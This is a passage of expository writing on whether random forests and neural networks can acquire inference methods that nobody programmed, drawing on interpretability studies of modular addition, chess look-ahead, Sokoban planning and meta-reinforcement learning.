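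Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when forecasting corn yields in Iowa. Yields there have risen as seed and farming methods improved, but a forest cannot forecast a record harvest. In some years the weather was also hotter and drier than any in the training data. For 2015, the forest's typical error was just over 10 per cent higher than an ordinary linear regression's. Astronomers have met the same limit in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), which uses a forest to predict the sizes of planets around other stars. Its prediction for the planet TOI-163 b stays the same for every stellar temperature below 4,500 kelvin, including temperatures outside the training range.

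A straight line fitted to the same eleven records would give exactly 30 at x = 15. Linear regression succeeds here because its designers assumed a line and the data happened to follow one, so its success doesn't show that it is better at acquiring methods. If the records had followed y = x², the best straight line would have given 135 at x = 15 instead of 225. The forest's ceiling of 20 shows that its hypothesis space is limited, as every learning system's is. Whether the forest could take up a different procedure needs a separate argument.

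### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Training fills in only the splits and the leaf values.
2. The code that walks through the trees and averages the leaves never changes.
3. Every input has the same fixed length.
4. The program remembers nothing from one input to the next.

The conclusion is that the forest cannot, by itself, come to use another procedure.

All four premises are true of an ordinary forest but, in the terms used earlier, training does put a method into the model. A forest trained on a bank's records contains a way of judging loan applications that no programmer wrote, and it works on new applicants. The conclusion therefore has to be limited to what can happen after training and to the general way the program gets from an input to an answer, which is the same for loans, letters and planets. EMYCIN's engine likewise stayed the same from one subject to the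 next.

In the formula for Turing's two kinds of rule, a forest's permanent F is the code that walks the trees and averages their outputs, and its changeable r is the set of trees. F compares inputs with the stored thresholds and averages the stored leaf values. Nothing in r can make F go back and repeat a step, or keep a result for later.

The fourth premise rules out even learning as modest as the post office's, where the cut-off moved by a kilogram after each mistake. If someone enters x = 15 a thousand times and reports each time that the correct answer is 30, the forest's answer will not change.

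### What "by itself" leaves out

The simplest way to improve a forest is to retrain it on more data, which can raise the highest value it predicts but doesn't change how it makes predictions. With extra records up to x = 20, the forest would handle x = 15 correctly, but at x = 25 it would predict at most 40, when the right answer is 50.

Engineers can also change the procedure. Zhang and colleagues first fit a linear regression to the data, then train a forest on the regression's errors and add the two predictions together. On y = 2x, the regression would supply nearly all of the combined prediction, which would be close to 30 at x = 15. In their simulations, the combination was more accurate than a plain forest, and the advantage was much larger when the test data went beyond the training range.

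The method in *Progression* (2024) makes a subtler change. It takes the weights w₁ to wₙ from an ordinary forest, which show how relevant each training record is to the new input. It uses them to fit a straight line near the new input, instead of averaging the answers as a standard forest would. The method can follow this line past the edge of the data, so it can extrapolate, which a standard forest can't do. It resembles the local linear forests that Friedberg and colleagues proposed in 2021 to improve the fit to smooth curves. The trees can stay the same, and only the code that reads them has to change.

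In each of these cases, engineers noticed the failure, understood its cause and wrote the new procedure. A forest has no part that could do any of this, so these improvements do not count against the argument.

### A tree for every function

A more serious challenge is that, for any procedure that gives one answer for each input of a fixed length, some tree gives all the same answers, so it may seem wrong to say that any procedure is beyond a forest. Computers store every input as a finite string of bits. A complete tree tests all n bits of the string on every branch, so it has a separate leaf for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings. *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) points out that such a tree can compute any function of the bits, since each leaf can hold whatever answer the function requires.

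The parity of a string shows what this equivalence costs. A string has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, so 10110 is odd and 10010 is even. A short loop works it out:

start with "even"

for each bit in turn, if the bit is 1, change "even" to "odd" or "odd" to "even"

This handles strings of any length. A tree that computes parity exactly has to test every bit on every branch, because changing an untested bit would change the parity but lead to the same leaf. It therefore needs 8 leaves for 3 bits, 1,048,576 for 20 bits, and more than a billion for 30 bits. Some functions need far fewer leaves. A tree that checks whether a 20-bit string contains a 1 needs only 21, because it can stop at the first 1 it finds.

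Using many trees does not solve the problem. If every leaf in a forest leaves at least one bit untested, each leaf covers as many odd strings as even ones, so each tree is right on exactly half of all strings. Across all trees and strings, there are then as many wrong votes as correct ones. But if the majority of trees were right on every string, there would be more correct votes than wrong ones. A forest whose majority is right on every string must therefore have at least one tree with a branch that tests all n bits.

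The parity tree also fails on new cases. Suppose an engineer trains a tree on every 20-bit string except one, and the algorithm keeps splitting groups until each leaf holds only odd strings or only even ones. The missing string will end up in a leaf with exactly one training string, which differs from it in a single bit and so has the opposite parity. The tree will therefore misclassify the missing string even after 1,048,575 correct examples, whereas a person who had noticed the rule would classify it correctly after a few dozen.

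Examples alone help so little here because there are so many possible rules. artint.info's *Limitations*, a textbook section on what can and cannot be learned from data, counts 2 to the power 2ᵐ yes-or-no functions of m bits, or 256 for three bits. Even with seven of the eight possible examples, two functions still fit, one for each answer to the eighth. A learner needs some bias to choose between them, and a tree's bias toward giving nearby inputs the same answer is wrong for parity, where changing any one bit changes the answer.

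The same textbook section shows how much depends on the choice of inputs. Computing the parity of three bits takes a large tree, but if someone adds the parity as a fourth input, the tree needs only one test. The forest would then be perfectly accurate on parity, but the method for computing it would be in the code that prepares the inputs.

### Neural networks as trees

The boldest version of the challenge draws on *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022), which argues that any neural network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. If a network can acquire a method that nobody programmed, apparently a tree can have that method too.

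The conversion is easiest to follow for networks made of on-off units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum forward; otherwise it is off and passes on zero. Which units are on depends on the network's input, but once we know which they are, all the layers reduce to a single weighted sum of the original inputs. A tree can reproduce this by testing the units one at a time, checking whether a weighted sum is above zero at each step. Each leaf holds the weighted sum that the network would compute for that pattern of units.

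Aytekin wrote out the decision tree for a tiny network trained to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. The network had four units in its inner layers, each with two settings, so the tree had 2⁴ = 16 leaves. Many branches were impossible, such as one for numbers below −1.16 but not below 0.32, and removing them left five leaves. The leaf for x above 1 holds the formula 3.47x − 2.83. At x = 2 this gives 4.11, close to the true value of 4. At x = 10 it gives about 31.9, while the true value is 100.

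The largest answer in that network's training data was 6.25, so its tree does not have the ceiling that limits a forest. This is because its tests can combine many inputs and its leaves hold formulas, whereas the trees in a forest test one input at a time and hold averages in their leaves. Standard forest training never produces trees like the network's.

Size is the greater difficulty. Each additional unit can double the number of branches, and Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already gives at least 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Some branches are impossible and others never occur in practice, but nobody could write out the tree to find out which. For units that respond smoothly instead of switching on and off, the exact tree is infinitely wide. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for networks of on-off units whose signals pass straight from input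 to output, but describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) found possible gaps in the mathematics of earlier conversions, such as the treatment of constant terms, and developed a faster algorithm. The number of nodes in their trees still grows exponentially with the number of units, and they expect problems of scale with tasks such as recognising images.

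Aytekin also covers recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running state. A recurrent network with suitable weights can carry out the parity loop on a string of any length. Converting it to a tree requires fixing the length in advance and laying out every step separately, so the tree works only for that length. The two agree on every string of that length, but the network carries one bit of information from step to step, while the tree has a leaf for every string. This difference does not matter in computability theory. Aytekin's result is about which answers a tree can give, so it does not show that a tree can take over a network's method.

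### Why fixed code is not enough

People tend to rely most on the second of the four premises, that the inference code never changes, but it is the weakest. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, also runs fixed code. It multiplies, adds and compares in the same order whatever its input and whatever weights training gives it. If fixed code were enough to prove that a random forest can't take up a new way of drawing inferences, it would prove the same for every transformer without an experiment. The universal Turing machine is a counterexample, since its table of rules is fixed and it can still carry out whatever method is on its tape.

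The limits on memory and input length do more, but they leave a gap as well. Imagine a forest whose input consists of five digits, which stand for two worked examples and a question. The digits 1, 2, 2, 4, 9 mean that 1 goes with 2, that 2 goes with 4, and that the user wants the number that goes with 9. A tree with at most 100,000 leaves, one for each combination of digits, could hold the correct straight-line answer to every such question. It would print 18 here, and 27 if the examples were 1 with 3 and 2 with 6. To an observer it would seem to learn a new rule from two examples, although it satisfies all four premises. (A transformer called TabPFN really does take a table of examples as part of its input, with its weights frozen.)

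This imaginary forest is a list of solved problems that soon becomes impossible to store. Ten examples and a question, all in two-digit numbers, have 10⁴² possible combinations. The argument therefore requires a premise about size and another about training, since the learning algorithm may never find a tree that could exist.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss similar premises while asking a different question, namely when training might produce a model that runs a search of its own, for instance by comparing possible plans. One factor is how wide a set of algorithms the training process can find, which they call model capacity and which is also known as algorithmic range. The second name is better here, because a model may be able to represent a vast number of functions and still have only one way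 of computing them. Their extreme case is a table that learns a separate answer for each input, which they say would never search. They consider recurrent networks and networks with a separate memory more likely to do so.

They also point out that a model's size strictly limits how complex a function it can represent, and that memory widens the range of functions by letting the model save intermediate results and build on them. Their discussion is theoretical and concerns search in particular, so we can't use it to determine which methods a given network has. But it identifies the properties that matter, and a forest does badly on all of them. If a forest has 100 trees and no branch has more than 20 tests, the program makes at most 2,000 comparisons, however hard the problem is, whereas the parity loop takes a million steps for a million-bit string.

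### What training can find

Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how hard it is for a training process to arrive at a given algorithm. Most training works by small improvements, so it can miss an excellent solution if the steps towards it bring no benefit themselves.

Tree learning has this weakness because it chooses one split at a time. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general, so practical algorithms take whichever split looks best at each point. It lists parity among the concepts that are hard for trees to learn. Among 20-bit strings, for example, half of those that start with 0 have odd parity, and so do half of those that start with 1. The first bit therefore gives no information about parity, and the same is true of any other bit until the remaining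 19 are known.

*Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (2023) proves this with a target function that usually gives the parity of one group of bits but, in a small fraction ε of cases, copies a bit from another group. The bits in the second group are decoys, since each predicts the answer slightly better than chance and no single bit in the parity group does. An algorithm that considers too few of the best-looking bits at each split considers only decoys, and its accuracy can't exceed ½ + ε. An algorithm that considers enough of them can find a tree with an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. That tree is also in the first algorithm's hypothesis space, but the narrower search doesn't find it.

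A forest's random choice of inputs sometimes forces a split that looks worthless, which could help but is not guaranteed to. Ferreira (2019), in *Models under which random forests perform badly*, constructed data on which Breiman's algorithm approaches the best predictor extremely slowly or may never reach it. He supported this with numerical experiments and what he called "mostly intuitive arguments", so his conclusion is less certain than a proof. He also found that predictions often improved greatly when a person, rather than the algorithm, forced the first splits onto inputs that the algorithm tended to ignore.

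A sound argument that a trained random forest cannot take up a new way of drawing inferences has to combine several facts. A trained forest answers each fixed-length input after a limited number of comparisons, and nothing it computes for one input affects how it handles the next. Trees that imitated a very different procedure would usually be too large to store, and training would seldom find them even if they fitted. This argument depends on details of forests that other programs need not share, unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that no system can acquire a richer set of hypotheses by learning.

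Putting a loop around a decision tree extends what the two can compute together. A tree with four leaves can take two inputs, the parity so far and the next bit, and return the new parity. For example, "even" and 1 give "odd". A short program can feed the tree the bits of a string in order, passing its last answer back each time as the parity so far. The combination then computes the parity of strings of any length, although the code that walks through the tree is unchanged. A universal Turing machine's table is also a finite list of situations and responses, so trees can hold that too. With a loop and an unlimited tape around them, they could carry out any program.

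A programmer would still have to supply the loop, the tape and the training records. A list of whole strings with their parities does not contain the four small cases needed to train the tree. To prepare those cases, someone would have to see that parity can be worked out one bit at a time, and would therefore already have found the method.

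## Can training give a network a method that nobody programmed?

Neural networks have a much wider algorithmic range than random forests, so training might find a method in them that no person put there.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave reasons to doubt that training can do this in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible moves and replies and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best so far. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, but engineers wrote the search itself.

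Byrnes accepted that some networks can in principle imitate any algorithm. He doubted that training would arrive at tree search, and he thought a network that did learn it would run it very badly, because it would have to use its many parallel multiplications to imitate a step-by-step computer that in turn imitated the search. He guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than the engineers' version. He had very low confidence in the post. After a discussion with a reader, he narrowed his claim to say only that any particular type of network will be unable to do some kinds of processing efficiently. In 2023 he added that readers should not assume he still agreed with all or even most of the post.

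Researchers can't tell a network's method from its answers, as with Turing's number puzzle, so they have to look inside the network to find out whether Byrnes was right.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add the numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, with the count returning to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

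The network soon got every training sum right but still got most unseen sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network did it. It treats each number as an angle, represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles by the identities

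cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A twelve-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is 270° and five hours are 150°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5. Therefore

cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

An angle of 60° has this cosine and sine, and 60° is two o'clock. To choose its answer, the network scores every candidate. If z is the candidate's angle, the score is

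cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This comes to 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock on the opposite side of the dial.

With 113 numbers around one dial, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which would make them hard to tell apart. The network in the main experiment used five dials at once. Moving up by one number turns them through 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full circle. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

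A pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also tested how removing parts of the output affected performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those five cut its error measure by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 inner units with short trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

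The learning algorithm could reach this method gradually, whereas tree learning has no gradual route to parity. For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method developed alongside the memorised answers, though the test results barely changed. The algorithm also included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values. This favoured the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than memorisation. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump did not happen without weight decay or some similar restraint.

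This is a very clear case of a network acquiring a method that nobody programmed. The training data held sums and answers but no procedure, nobody wrote the procedure into the code, and it works on thousands of sums that were not in the training data. But the network can do only this kind of sum, and it has no symbol for any number above 112. The method also relies on identities that mathematicians have known for centuries.

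The task doesn't determine the method either. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on modular addition learn one of two procedures. One, which they named "Clock", resembles the addition of angles above. The other, "Pizza", is unfamiliar to people, though they can follow an explanation of it. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studied a network so simple that a person can write down weights that solve the problem. It notes that models whose inner features stay random do not show the delayed jump on such tasks, which suggests that the jump depends on training those features.

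### Looking ahead in chess

Chess provides a case closer to Byrnes's example, which was search. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero that combines a neural network with a programmed tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the search and studied the network alone. The network chose each move in a single pass through 15 layers and still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

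The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. If the network's choice changes much, it was relying on what it had stored there. The square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. Copying its numbers in the tenth layer lowered the chance of the right first move, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 per cent.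 For the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares, the equivalent drop was from 50 to about 37 per cent.

They also found that one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the immediate one. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple separate model that reads information out of a network's internal numbers. It identified the later move's square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained the same way on an untrained copy of the network.

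These tests showed that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. When Cruz disrupted the squares belonging to one promising line, the network often switched to another. He traced its look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal there was faint. Similar parts of the network handled the third, fifth and seventh moves, but their importance varied greatly with features of the position, such as whether the opponent recaptures on the same square or checkmate is near. These results fit a family of related routines better than they fit one general search.

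A programmed method did shape the data from which the network learned to look ahead. According to Jenner and colleagues, the network was trained on records of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, and engineers had programmed those searches. But the network received only the conclusions of the searches, not the steps that led to them. It learned during training how to reach similar conclusions in 15 layers.

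### Planning in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game by trial and error, with a reward for each box in place and a small penalty for each step. Its memory is laid out like the board, and it runs each of its three layers three times before every move. It has no search code and no built-in model of what its moves will do.

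Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of this type and used a probe to predict its future box pushes from that memory. The predictions were at least 90 per cent accurate 50 steps ahead. When they overwrote the stored direction on difficult levels, the network's action changed to match in 49 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they counted success with any alternative direction that did not immediately jam the box.

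Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added signals to the network's memory that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. When added to the last layer, these signals made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box along it in 80.6 per cent. With random signals of similar strength, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. In snapshots from training, readable plans appeared at about the same stage as the ability to solve more levels when given extra time.

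The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which Bush and colleagues compared to bidirectional search. Planning programs in this field seldom work that way. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the mechanism in the weights. For each direction, the network has several grids of numbers, and a high number on a square means a box there will go in that direction. Small groups of weights lengthen a path by a square or so at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so a different path can form. When two paths for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

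To test this account, they wiped the long-term memory in the 59 grids that hold paths, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of grids, they also wiped 37 path grids chosen at random, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same kinds of mechanism.

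The two Taufeeque papers differ on whether to call this search. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because its probes found no such values. The 2025 paper describes rival paths, but says the network settles on one largely because it connected first. Either way, the network builds, discards and revises plans by a procedure that nobody programmed.

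### Collections of shortcuts

Other abilities rely on less tidy methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models did short sums. They found that the models used a small set of units. Each unit responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. They found no general procedure for addition and no table of memorised answers.

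Suppose that when a model adds 37 + 48, one unit makes answers in the eighties more likely and another makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Only 85 fits both, so the model gets the sum right without carrying a digit. If the units leave two candidates for some other sum, the model may get that sum wrong. *Clustering and Alignment* mentions a contrasting result by Quirke and Barez, in which transformers split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one for each digit, and treat the positions differently. So one cannot infer the method from the task here either.

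These shortcuts are more like MYCIN's rules than like long division, and they are probably brittle for the same reason. They suggest that a model can add correctly without having a general method for adding. But nobody wrote the shortcuts, so they are not evidence that people programmed what the model does.

A network can also contain a good method and not use it in its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same basic criteria, so these failures were not rare. In 45.6 per cent of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

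When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests that Jenner's group had used, the future moves were still present in the network and still influenced it, so a breakdown in look-ahead does not seem to explain the lost solutions. Of those solutions, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move in its place. Its later layers gave increasing weight to safety. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this, it played the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

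Most sacrifices in chess are bad, so preferring safe moves is a sensible default, but here that preference overrode a correct calculation. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a method, and a network found to contain a method may still fail to use it when it should.

### What a learned method costs to run

Byrnes's estimate of a millionfold penalty looks much too high for Sokoban. The network that Taufeeque's group studied has only about 1.3 million weights, and Bush and colleagues cite results in which networks of this type outperform MuZero, a DeepMind program with an engineer-written tree search, at this game. Byrnes had imagined a network copying the engineers' algorithm, but training produced a different one that suits the network. It lengthens paths by applying the same small operation to every square at once, which graphics processors do well, so the network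 avoids the penalty of imitating a step-by-step computer.

His argument still has some force. He was writing about a generic network, whereas the Sokoban network's designers had given it a board-shaped memory and repeated layers, both of which suit the game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another type and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic setting. None of these experiments found a network that had learned Monte Carlo tree search, and Leela still normally runs with the programmed version.

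Byrnes also objected that a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps. Cruz's results fit this objection. Leela's network has 15 layers, and its look-ahead fades at about the seventh move, while a programmed search can continue for as long as someone lets it run.

The Sokoban network partly gets round the limit because its memory carries over from one move to the next. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box. This reduces its reward, but its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When Taufeeque's group made it wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared, which suggests that it was circling to gain time. However, when the group adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors, it solved every board up to 15 squares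 wide and failed from 16 upwards, no matter how long it waited.

Language models can get extra steps by writing out their reasoning. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, so it must produce each word or part of a word in 96 stages. Each piece then becomes part of its input for the next pass. If it writes 500 pieces before answering, it goes through 48,000 stages, although only the written text carries results from the end of one pass to the start of the next. For example, a model could write "odd" or "even" after each bit of a long string, supplying the loop that a programmer had to build around the four-leaf tree.

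A reader raised a version of this with Byrnes, pointing out that GPT-3 could answer some questions only when the prompt encouraged it to talk them through. Byrnes agreed that this helped "definitely to some extent", but doubted that a page of notes would let a model develop an idea, treat it as a single unit and then build on it. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, an early example from 2025, which learned to correct itself partway through its reasoning. A model can still do only so much in a single pass, but that limit is no longer a good guide to what it can work out over thousands of passes.

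### The model or the learning algorithm

In Nanda's experiment, the permanent F in the formula for Turing's two kinds of rule is the code that runs the network and adjusts its weights, and r is the weights. F did not change during training, but by the end r held a method for adding. If we count F and r together as one system, a fixed program acquired a method that its makers had not written.

The learning algorithm itself acquired nothing. Given a new network with random weights, it has to start again and is no better at producing addition than it was before. The method ended up in the model. But a model with frozen weights already has the method when it is first used, so it did not acquire the method through use.

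Nanda and colleagues were in the position of Turing's ignorant teacher. They chose the task, the network and the weight decay, but after the network had learned to add, they needed a great deal of manual work to find out how it did so.

The Sokoban network gives another reason to distinguish a model's method from the algorithm that trained it. Training penalised every step, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path grids do not record how long a path is. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect sooner, and the researchers used this quirk to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned model that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That label is open to dispute because the selection process involves no clear estimate of each path's total penalty. But the network's procedure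 clearly differs from that of the learning algorithm, which adjusted weights over hundreds of millions of moves. The finished network lays out a route within a few moves, even in a warehouse it has never seen. Once the learning algorithm is switched off, the network's weights stay fixed, so its way of planning does not improve however many warehouses it encounters.

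## Can a network go on learning after its weights are frozen?

A network with frozen weights still calculates activations, the intermediate values that depend on the current input, and a recurrent network carries some of them from one step to the next as a memory. A network can get better at a task through changes in its activations alone, though what it can learn this way depends heavily on its training.

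### Two slot machines

In a two-armed bandit problem, a gambler has 100 pulls to divide between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The gambler has to try both to find out which is better, but every pull on the worse machine loses money on average.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 such pairs of machines. At each pull, the network received its last choice, the reward that followed and the number of the pull. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, adjusted the weights. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for bandits, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. These results average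 the best five of 100 training settings, which the researchers picked on half of the test pairs and scored on the other half. When they withheld the reward from the input, the network did no better than chance.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reported similar results at about the same time, with up to 50 machines. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins method and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins method. To find out why it fell behind, the researchers trained the same type of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and that network did as well as the method itself. The original network could therefore have held a better procedure than the one it learned by trial and error, which is the same problem decision trees have with parity.

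In the formula for Turing's two kinds of rule, the frozen weights are part of the permanent F, and the memory holds r. After a run of wins on the left, r amounts to the ephemeral rule "pull left". The post office's program had the same structure, but a person wrote its instruction to move the cut-off by one kilogram after a mistake, whereas nobody wrote the bandit network's method of updating its memory. The network's memory lasted for only one pair of machines, because the researchers cleared it before each new pair.

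### A learner unlike its trainer

The procedure the network runs can differ a good deal from the algorithm that trained it. In one of Wang's experiments, the network had five pulls to make among eleven machines. One of the first ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid a tenth of the winning machine's number, so a payment of 0.2 meant that machine 2 was the winner. On the first pull, the eleventh machine pays 0.55 on average and any other pays 1.4. But a player who starts with the eleventh and then keeps pulling the winner collects 20.55 on average over the five pulls, while one who tries the others in turn until finding the winner collects 11. The trained network started with the eleventh machine and then went straight to the winner.

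A second experiment used the two-step task, which neuroscientists devised to distinguish two kinds of learning. Suppose door 1 leads to the red room three times out of four and otherwise to the blue room, and door 2 does the reverse. One room usually gives a reward and the other seldom does. A player takes door 1, ends up in the blue room and gets a reward. A "model-free" learner, which only strengthens rewarded actions, becomes more likely to take door 1 again. A "model-based" learner, which uses knowledge of where the doors lead, switches to door 2 because it leads to the blue room more often.

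The network switched, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and her co-authors warned that other explanations of this pattern are possible. In 2018 Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and others from the group returned to the task in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They found that the network's reward prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse an outcome was than predicted, closely matched those of a model-based algorithm, not those of a model-free one. This is stronger evidence than the choices alone, but it doesn't show that the network compares possible plans step by step.

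The same 2018 paper measured the network's learning rate, meaning how far a single surprising reward shifted its choices. The rate was higher when payout probabilities changed often, as it is for people. These rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 learning rate that the training algorithm had used to adjust the weights.

### Three conditions and an objection

Wang and her co-authors call this effect meta-reinforcement learning, because one reinforcement learning algorithm produces another. Their 2018 paper gives three conditions that together are sufficient for it.

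1. The network is recurrent, and its inputs include its recent actions and rewards.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights.
3. It trains on a series of related tasks instead of a single one.

They proposed that the brain also meets these conditions, and that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to become a separate learning system.

"Sufficient" is too strong if it means that training reliably produces a good learner. One of their tasks was adapted from a classic study of monkeys, in which one of two unfamiliar objects always hides food, so a single try is enough to tell which. The networks chose between pictures instead of objects. In the 2016 experiments, 43 per cent of training runs with the best settings produced a network that performed as well as possible, compared with 26 per cent for a simpler design. In 2018, 14 of 50 runs succeeded. The successful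 networks chose correctly from the second try onwards, with pictures they had not seen in training.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that these results shouldn't surprise anyone. A player who can't see which machine is better can do well only by taking past rewards into account, so any good policy must depend on history. Reinforcement learning often finds good policies for the problems it trains on, so it should find one here. Shah accepted that one could describe such a policy as a separate learning algorithm, but he objected to people treating the results as evidence that networks develop an internal search, which nobody can establish from behaviour in a bandit task.

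He was right about search, but his objection doesn't overturn the main finding. The bandit network, however predictable it was, is a counterexample to the claim that a program with frozen weights can't learn at run time. The objection does raise the possibility that the network only follows a crude habit, such as staying with whichever machine paid last.

### What the memory holds

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that training of this kind produces something close to a Bayes-optimal learner, which does as well on average as anyone could by knowing how the tasks were generated but not which task had come up. They described its memory as tracking sufficient statistics, a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for the decision, which is more than a crude habit would need.

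For a slot machine, the numbers of wins and losses are enough. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, then after s wins in n pulls the chance of a win on the next pull is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

A machine with two wins in three pulls gets 3/5, or 0.6. The order of the wins doesn't matter, so "win, loss, win" and "loss, win, win" should lead to the same memory state. A player who remembers only the last result can't calculate this figure.

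Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on ten tasks that involved predicting the next observation and four bandit tasks, all simple enough for the best possible learner to be known. The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimal learner's. The researchers then trained a small network to translate between the internal states of the trained networks and those of the optimal learner, and checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs.

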